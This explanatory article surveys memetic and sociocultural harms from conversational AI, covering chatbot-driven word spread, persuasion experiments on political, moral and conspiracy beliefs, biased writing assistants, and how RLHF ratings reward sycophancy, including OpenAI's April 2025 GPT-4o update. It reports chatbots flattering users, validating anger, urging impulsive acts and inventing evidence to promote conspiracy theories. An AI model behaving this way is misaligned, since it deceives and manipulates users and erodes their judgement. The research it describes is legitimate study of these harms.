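# Memetic and sociocultural harms from conversational AI and their place in AI safety work

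## What counts as a memetic or sociocultural harm?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT use large language models to converse with people in ordinary language. Memetic and sociocultural harms are harmful changes to a population's words, beliefs and norms that arise when very many people talk to the same few chatbots. Discussion of chatbot safety often starts with particular answers, such as a false statement, an insult or instructions for a weapon, but these harms can arise even when every answer looks harmless and nobody intends the result.

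The spread of "delve" is a small, well-measured example of such a change. For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), researchers transcribed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. Words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, including "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in speech after its release. To account for general drift in podcast talk, the researchers compared each word with a combination of words that ChatGPT does not favour, matched to the word's earlier trend. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people chatted briefly with a program that kept to certain words. Participants' use of those words in later speech rose by 36 percentage points, and only 15 people had noticed anything about the program's vocabulary. The podcasts are all in English and the experiment lasted one session. Still, nobody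 could have found this change by reading chats one at a time, because a single "delve" in a reply is ordinary English.

### How one model's habits reach a billion people

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. In post-training, people or automated systems rate its answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the answers that score well. The ratings shape how the model writes as well as what it says. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that post-training narrows a model's output towards whatever raters find uncontroversial. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) discuss evidence in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* that the overuse of words like "delve" begins with the ratings. They point out that the habit may reflect real human preferences,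 but those of the raters rather than the users.

Everyone who uses the same chatbot encounters the same habits. A chatbot usually gives one answer, whereas a search engine lists pages that disagree with one another. Switching to another company's chatbot doesn't help much, because rival models are similar. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) attributes this similarity to overlapping training data, methods and designs. It cites a test in which models of different makes and sizes, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of the same two answers.

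ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The figure is OpenAI's own, and the number of separate people may be lower because OpenAI's method can count one person several times through multiple accounts, devices and cookies (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). If the true number were one billion, each user read one answer a week, and one answer in a thousand contained a particular phrase, about a million people would read that phrase every week.

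How far a word spreads also depends on the shape of the network. The podcast researchers simulated a population whose members copy words from their neighbours, and included one speaker whose words never change. That speaker's favoured word spread much further when the speaker was at a hub with many connections than at a random point, and it reached people who had no contact with the hub. Someone who has never used a chatbot can therefore pick up its word choices from colleagues who have.

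### Memes and cultural evolution

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that passes from mind to mind, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. He modelled the meme on the gene, which suggests that a meme that is easy to copy will spread whether or not it benefits the people who carry it. The term "memetic harm" is based on this idea.

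Other researchers, including Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, built a science of cultural evolution that relies less on the analogy with genes. They treat culture as a stock of variants that arise, get copied with changes, and spread or die out. They define culture as information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from one another through teaching, imitation and similar means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) calls this definition typical of the field.

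A classic use of this approach explains why Italian women in the nineteenth century went from having about five children each to about two. Natural selection can hardly account for the change, since women could have raised more than two healthy children. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman argued that women learned the practice from peers and from their mothers' generation. Their mathematics showed that copying the majority would not have been enough, and that women had to be disposed to adopt the small-family preference while only a few people around them held it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once people learn from others besides their parents, a trait can spread even if it lowers the biological fitness of those who bear it. Whether such a trait is bad for its carriers depends on what one measures, because fitness here means descendants, and a smaller family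 may have suited these women very well.

Few researchers now accept memes in Dawkins's strict sense. Genes are copied very accurately, while a person who hears a story or a recipe keeps the gist and builds a new version from memory, taste and purpose. In *Defining and explaining culture*, Sperber and Claidière (2008) distinguish processes that preserve a cultural item from processes that construct it afresh. If people mostly reconstruct cultural items, a theory about competing copies leaves most cultural transmission unexplained.

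Much of the meme concept survives this objection. Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, draws on Boyd and Richerson to argue that selection can build up adaptations without exact copying, so both defenders and critics of memes are wrong to require it. Most current work in the field requires even less. Researchers track how common a variant is over time and explain the change by how individuals learn. In this work, a meme is any idea, phrase, practice or style that people copy, with changes, from a mind or a text.

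The objection gives more reason to worry about chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reviews experiments in which weak biases that many people share pull large groups towards the same categories. Like a person retelling a story, a chatbot constructs each answer afresh, but the same model produces everyone's answers. A slant in that model pushes a thousand retellings the same way, whereas some of the distortions cancel out when a thousand people retell the story themselves.

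### Machine culture

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that intelligent machines now take part in all three processes of cultural evolution. They add variation by producing new images, texts and strategies. They transmit culture, as when a student learns from a chatbot, and select it, as when a recommender system decides which song or post people see. This claim requires a broader definition of culture than Boyd and Richerson's, which covers only what people learn from other members of their species and so would exclude anything they learn from a program. The paper quietly broadens this to learning from "other individuals".

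A definition of memetic or sociocultural harm should not count every change that machines make to culture as damage, because some of these changes are improvements. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with moves that experts found bizarre. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but it rose suddenly after the match, partly because players adopted the program's strategies and partly because they began to invent moves that neither people nor the machine had played before. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a similar effect in a laboratory experiment, which compared 15 populations that had three machines in their first generation with 15 that were wholly human. Strategies that people seldom find for themselves, but can easily learn, persisted after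 the machines that had introduced them were gone.

### Three tests for a harm

Three tests together mark out the harms at issue:

- The effect appears in the aggregate. Someone who examined any one conversation would miss it or judge it trivial.
- It travels through ideas, words or norms that people take up and may pass on.
- Some stated standard makes the change a harm, and it is possible to say what evidence would show that the standard had not been breached.

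"Sociocultural harm" is damage to a population's shared beliefs, norms, relationships or diversity of thought. "Memetic harm" is the subset in which an idea or behaviour spreads for reasons unrelated to its value to the people who adopt it.

The tests exclude many serious harms. If a chatbot persuades one patient to stop taking insulin, the harm is grave but limited to that patient. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a case that passes the aggregate test but fails the one about ideas, in which a citizen uses AI to send an agency thousands of plausible comments on a proposed rule, overwhelming its staff. The volume of comments does the damage, and nobody's beliefs have to change. Deliberate propaganda differs because its author has an aim. In January 2024, for example, AI-generated calls in Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and urged them not to vote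 in the primary.

Memetic and sociocultural harms are hardest to separate from technical risk, which comes from what a model itself does or can do, such as deceiving people, pursuing unwanted goals or escaping human control. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues assume models with none of these faults and argue that social damage can still follow. The causes can overlap, though, because a cultural effect may begin with an ordinary fault of post-training, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Developers can sometimes correct such effects in post-training. OpenAI's later models, for example, used "delve" less than people do. The boundaries with other kinds of harm are also unclear. Many individual harms can together establish a norm, and a company's choice of default opinions for its chatbot, if made for commercial reasons, falls somewhere between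 accident and propaganda. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that includes cultural change but results mainly from AI replacing people.

Early surveys of language model risks had no separate category for memetic or sociocultural harms. In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind sorted the risks into six areas, including toxicity, misinformation, malicious use and harms from human–computer interaction. Several of their entries touch on norms, but none of the six areas was specifically about slow cultural change. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later cited the survey for its attention to model faults such as bias, while Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, cited it for the point that models carry values their users did not choose.

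### Who may judge the change?

Suppose a population becomes more certain of a false medical claim, such as that a common blood-pressure tablet causes memory loss. Each chatbot answer might be hedged and defensible by itself ("some patients report..."). The certainty develops afterwards, as people repeat what they read and take one another's agreement for confirmation. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows why such agreement can be weak evidence. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That drops to 60% if they all repeat one source that is right 60% of the time, though they look just as unanimous as a crowd with good evidence. The case passes all three tests, and the standard for calling it harmful is firm, because if people stop taking the tablets and have more strokes, the strokes count as harm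 whatever anyone has come to believe.

Suppose a chatbot talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. One such conversation fails the aggregate test, but a million would pass it, and their effect would clearly travel through ideas. By the standard of true belief, however, the change is a gain. A critic might still object to the means if the chatbot persuaded by charm or persistence rather than with evidence the user could check, because the same method would work equally well for a false conclusion.

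"Delve" easily passes the first two tests, but is a doubtful case for the third. Its spread may reduce variety in speech, or stigmatize people who write in a second language and rely on a chatbot for formal English, but either harm is small for one verb. The change also partly reversed. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* reports that "delve" fell below its old level in speech after the press made it notorious, and *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) lists it first among words that rose and then fell in scientific writing. The cause is less settled than the podcast researchers suggest. In 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, Anderson and colleagues found a moderate rise across 20 AI-associated words and none in their synonyms, but the rise in "delve" alone could have been chance, and they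 leave open whether AI caused the shift. The word matters mainly as a way to track how chatbots influence people. If people pick up vocabulary from chatbots without noticing, they might also pick up assumptions and values, although they may be more careful about their convictions than their word choice.

The third test is hard to apply to values, because a change in values also changes the people who would judge it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno stress that human values have never been a fixed baseline, since writing, print and the search engine all altered how people think. They argue that whether reliance on AI improves matters depends on the comparison, "relative to what baseline, for whom". If ten years of chatbot advice led a society to care less about family duty and more about personal fulfilment, its people would have lost something by their old values but become slightly more mature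 by their new ones.

Neither the earlier values nor the later ones are enough to settle whether a change in values was harmful. Judging by the earlier values makes every moral reform a harm, including those that almost everyone now welcomes, and judging by the later ones excuses any manipulation that is thorough enough. Many people would rather look at how the change came about, and ask whether those affected could notice it, argue with it and refuse it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take a collective version of this view when they define the harm as damage to a society's capacity to work out and pursue its own interests. Only 15 of 496 people noticed the chatbot's vocabulary, which suggests that chatbot influence can fail such a test. But most of growing up fails it too, since children absorb an accent, a religion and a sense of what is rude without noticing or consenting, and hardly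 anyone calls that a harm.

If chatbots differ from other influences on people's values, the difference lies in who exerts the influence. A child learns from parents, neighbours, teachers and friends, who disagree with one another and whom the child can later challenge. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that a small number of developers could nudge the values of whole populations in the same direction, through private conversations and without being accountable to any established body. This objection holds even if the new values are good, so it concerns power as much as culture. Anyone claiming that the values themselves have become worse also needs to specify whose values, and from what date, serve as the standard.

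## How much does talking with a chatbot change a person's opinions?

In experiments, a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade usually moves a person's stated opinion by 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Much of that shift fades within a month. In most of the experiments, people rate a statement, chat with the chatbot and rate the statement again, and the researchers compare them with people who had a different conversation or none.

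### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. People who talked with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the position it argued for 11.8 points more than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, when the researchers followed up with some of the people who had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

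The experiments also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people worry about tailored propaganda. The most effective of eight instructions told the model to supply facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

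Someone with modest equipment can also make a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would change a person's opinion most, and used it to pick the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. No company's rules on persuasion would apply to someone who did the same.

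The more persuasive settings were also less accurate. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81% were accurate. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time when instructed to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining every persuasive feature would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product of the effort to persuade. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

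Opinions of well-known candidates are harder to change. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Lin and colleagues randomly matched 2,306 citizens before the 2024 American presidential election with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the participants knew it would try to persuade them. Waldron (2026) reports for Cornell University, in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Science News reports that the larger shift was towards Trump, but Czarnek, one of the researchers, also gave Science in Poland the 3.9-point figure for Harris.

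The same team found shifts of about 10 points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. In a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift also reached double digits. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the effect persisted a month later. They compare these shifts with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. That comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage a little, because warming to a candidate is easier than switching one's vote. Science News reports that the chats seldom changed how the American participants planned to vote.

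Chatbots now also persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for success. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, and the chatbots shifted them 4.6 points further. Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters.

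That study also has the longest follow-up of any experiment described here. Between five and ten months after the conversations, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements, which we might expect them to hold more firmly than views on a tax or a candidate. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral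 questions.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 participants contributed to that figure. Ratings of the other four acts barely changed.

Regression to the mean could also explain the change in ratings. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle of the scale when people are asked again, because part of what made them extreme was chance. The chatbot always pushed in that same direction, arguing for leniency when a first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. The comparison acts would not necessarily reveal regression to the mean, since they mixed high and low first ratings, and drifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this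 explanation out, but a larger experiment that chose the direction of persuasion at random would be more convincing.

Two of the paper's stronger claims also need qualifying. The later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the chat, although Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, based on participants rating the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice an attempt at persuasion without disliking it.

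### Writing assistants

A program can change a person's opinion without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. These participants' posts leaned towards that answer, and so did their responses to a later attitude survey.

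Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two later experiments that Mor Naaman, who worked on that study, and his team ran with just over 2,500 people in total. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, while an assistant offered to finish their sentences with arguments for one side. On a scale from 1 to 5, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who had not used it. That is a little under an eighth of the scale, roughly comparable to the 12 points of the British political chats. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of participants who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

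Telling people that the AI could make mistakes did not protect them. Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of three experiments on a classification task. Participants who knew about the AI's errors generally made fewer errors themselves and were less likely to pick up its systematic mistake. In one experiment, however, the warning helped only after the AI had stopped making suggestions and people decided alone. The tasks may explain why the two sets of results differ. A classification has a right answer, so a person who has been warned can catch a wrong one, whereas a one-sided argument about the death penalty may contain no errors.

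*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how the assistants change opinions. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from ideas that a biased assistant had put in front of them. They then rewrote the ideas they accepted in their own tone and added their own experiences, so the assistant's framing became part of their reasoning. On this account, people write an opinion down before they fully hold it. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its account doesn't easily cover the people in Naaman's experiments who rejected every suggestion. Reading arguments from one side while trying to form a view may have been enough to influence them.

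### Conspiracy theories

In the best-known study of chatbot persuasion, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then answered their reasons with counter-evidence. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments. These effects are very large, since corrections usually do little to change the minds of committed believers.

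Later studies support the finding. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, reproduced it in two experiments with 2,193 Americans, one of which had a control group that chatted about unrelated topics. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) examined belief in theories that were only days old, after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Discussing the theories with the chatbot reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a fact sheet did. In some analyses, but not others, the same people were also less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

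A chatbot can spread a conspiracy theory about as well as it can correct one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, and said it gave them more new information.

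True arguments still had some advantages. In the first of the four experiments, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A second chat that immediately corrected the false claims also reversed the damage, at least in the short run, leaving people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

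People's willingness to share the theory fell much more after chats against it than it rose after chats in its favour. After a chat against the theory, the share who would post in its favour on social media fell by 24 percentage points. After a chat in its favour, that share rose by about 9 points with two of the four models tested, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The other two models produced no significant rise either. For a harm that depends on people repeating what they hear, changes in willingness to share matter as much as changes in private belief. However, the posts were mock-ups, and participants only stated how likely they would be to share them.

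An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the amount by which GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories to 4.6 points, but barely reduced its ability to correct them. Some effect remained because a chatbot can mislead with true facts by selecting them carefully and leaving out context. When the researchers instead allowed models to invent evidence, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

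### Why the conversations work

The best-supported explanation for why chatbots persuade is the number of factual claims they make. In the British experiments of 2025, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly in the comparison with elite debaters, by limiting the chatbots to the length and speed of the debaters' messages. The chatbots then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their advantage over debaters who had trained against them disappeared.

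The work on conspiracy theories also suggests that the effect depends on facts and evidence. *Just the Facts* tested possible causes by removing them one at a time, for example by halving the length of the replies or telling the chatbot to inform rather than persuade. Only an instruction to argue without facts and evidence weakened the effect substantially. In the Canadian election experiment, the effect also fell by more than half when the chatbot could not cite facts.

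A claim does not have to be true to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. It is unclear why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

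Many people regard chatbots as neutral, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why users defer to them. But chatbots seem able to persuade people without that perception. In the experiments of *Just the Facts*, the chatbot still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, and when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. Waldron describes another study in which chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs even though people thought they were talking to a human expert.

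Distrust can still weaken the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested chatbots that defended the consensus view of economists, and found them less persuasive when people saw them as politically biased. In experiments by Costello and colleagues on promoting conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users moved less. These results are compatible if people can be persuaded by a source they don't consider neutral but discount one they see as a political opponent.

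The evidence is less consistent on whether the conversation itself matters. In the British experiments, a chat was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But in *Just the Facts*, the effect also held with a single message written to answer the person's own reasons, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. If people are persuaded mostly by the claims, a conversation may be more persuasive mainly because it has room for more of them.

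### From paid participants to the public

The experiments show what can happen when someone sits through a persuasive conversation, but they don't show how chatbots affect public opinion. Most participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers almost always instructed the chatbot to persuade, an instruction ordinary chatbots don't have. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots shifted political views without that instruction, but the size of the effect in everyday use is unknown.

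Most of the studies also rely on self-reported attitudes. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment, measured behaviour instead. The researchers invited people who had recently posted abusive comments on Reddit to talk with a chatbot about it, and 893 took part. Many talked in good faith and some expressed remorse, but over the next month their behaviour did not differ significantly from that of a control group. The chats took place in 2023 and early 2024, with older models, and a habit of posting abuse is probably harder to change than an opinion about policy.

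Conversation did change behaviour in a charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested both an AI and professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The stake was also small, and people may give away a pound more easily than they change their vote.

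Outside an experiment, people have to start the conversation themselves, which Rand calls a high bar. The conversations with debaters and their AI rivals lasted a median of 14 minutes, and it is unclear how many people would spend that long discussing policy with a program without being paid. A chatbot could still bring up politics unasked. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gave Science News the example of someone asking about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Writing assistants don't need anyone to start a political conversation, because they supply opinions to people who only wanted help with a sentence.

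Conversations with a chatbot change average public opinion much less than they change a participant's opinion. Suppose a conversation moves people by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and a tenth of the public has one. The average opinion moves by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points. If a third of the effect lasts a month, less than 0.07 points remain. News, friends and rival campaigns also compete for attention, and some will push opinion the other way.

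Even 0.2 points could matter in a very close vote. Imagine an election with seven million voters, about as many as Pennsylvania had in 2024, in which 700,000 people have the conversation shortly before polling day. If their support for the two candidates is spread evenly over the scale, 2% of them start within 2 points of the midpoint on the side that the chatbot argues against. A 2-point shift would move those 14,000 people across the midpoint. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. But the even spread is a generous assumption, because in a polarised race most voters are far from the midpoint and a 2-point shift would not change their vote.

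Small shifts could also add up over repeated conversations. If each conversation adds 2 points and two-thirds of the gain fades within a month, someone who has one conversation a month levels off at about 3 points (2 + 2/3 + 2/9 and so on), and someone who has one a week at about 8. This assumes that repeated conversations are as effective as the first and that the effect fades at a steady rate. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repetition among the questions for future research. In their follow-up, about a seventh of the effect was left after as long as ten months, which suggests that the fading slows. If so, the totals would be higher.

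Shifts in opinion add up only if they go in the same direction. If two opposing campaigns both use persuasive chatbots, much of their influence may cancel out. A slant in a popular chatbot's everyday answers pushes all of its users the same way, and competing chatbots with similar training may share it. Over several years, such a slant could therefore change public opinion more than a campaign chatbot that is far more persuasive in a single conversation.

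## What does a chatbot's habit of agreeing do to its users?

A chatbot can influence people by agreeing with whatever they already think. This sycophancy encourages supporters and opponents of a policy equally, so the average opinion may hardly change. But people on both sides may become surer of themselves and less willing to admit a mistake.

Some kinds of sycophancy are easier to measure than others. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes agreement with false facts, agreement with bad reasoning, and sycophancy about feelings. Anyone can look up the error if a chatbot confirms that Sydney is the capital of Australia. But a chatbot that agrees with a student that one failed exam could well ruin their future has endorsed a poor inference, and there is no reference answer to check it against. Most early tests covered only factual claims, although personal advice is now one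 of the most common uses of chatbots.

### How ratings reward agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes a two-step process by which post-training can make a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of post-training that relies on people's ratings.

In the first step, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. The difference is usually the natural logarithm of the odds that people pick the first answer over the second. If one answer agrees with the user, the other corrects the user, and raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the agreeing answer scores about 0.4 higher.

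In the second step, developers adjust the chatbot to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the chances so that they add up to one. The number β measures how strongly the developers favour high scores.

If a chatbot endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, the odds of agreement are 1 to 4. Suppose raters mildly prefer agreement, so that all agreeing answers score 0.4 higher than all corrections. Setting β to 1 then multiplies the odds by about 1.5, and the chatbot agrees 27% of the time. Setting β to 5 repeats that multiplication five times, and the chatbot agrees 65% of the time.

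Real scores vary from answer to answer, so a reward model can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. This can happen if they overwhelmingly reject a few of the agreeing answers. The outcome also depends on how often the chatbot endorses a falsehood to begin with. If it does so only once in a thousand answers, even the stronger push leaves the rate below 1%.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Either way, collecting prompts from both sides of a debate doesn't remove the bias, because raters can reward agreement with each side.

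Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, where the reward models scored truthful answers higher. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, and the test covers only questions with a right answer.

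A strong default may also be hard for users to override. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individual choice versus group loyalty. The models soon favoured that side on new topics, and with more training they became worse at arguing the other side on request. If agreement works the same way, asking a chatbot to be critical may help less than users expect, though the researchers didn't test this.

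### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

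OpenAI's explanation fits the theory well. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed.

User approval also affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it followed the users' judgment over the testers'. Measuring whether people like a model can't show whether they like it for the wrong reason. OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour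 as grounds to block a release.

### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

One of their three tests used 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. People endorsed the asker's conduct 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The paper labels each model with its difference from the human rate, so this appears to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the average model near 87%. These rates exclude answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. The typical model took a clear stand on only 885 of the requests, but the researchers found the same pattern when they counted the other answers in different ways.

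Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post chosen, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. When the models had to pick one of the forum's two verdicts, they cleared the poster 51% of the time. The third test used statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of the statements on which they took a clear stand.

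The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such approval affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers used two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

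People who talked with the approving version of the chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the two experiments where people only imagined a dispute and read a single reply. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain these effects.

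Participants nevertheless preferred the approving chatbot. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher, trusted it somewhat more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. According to the preprint, they also described the approving and disapproving chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. If developers train on such ratings, the next model will be even more sycophantic.

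The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, and only after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict.

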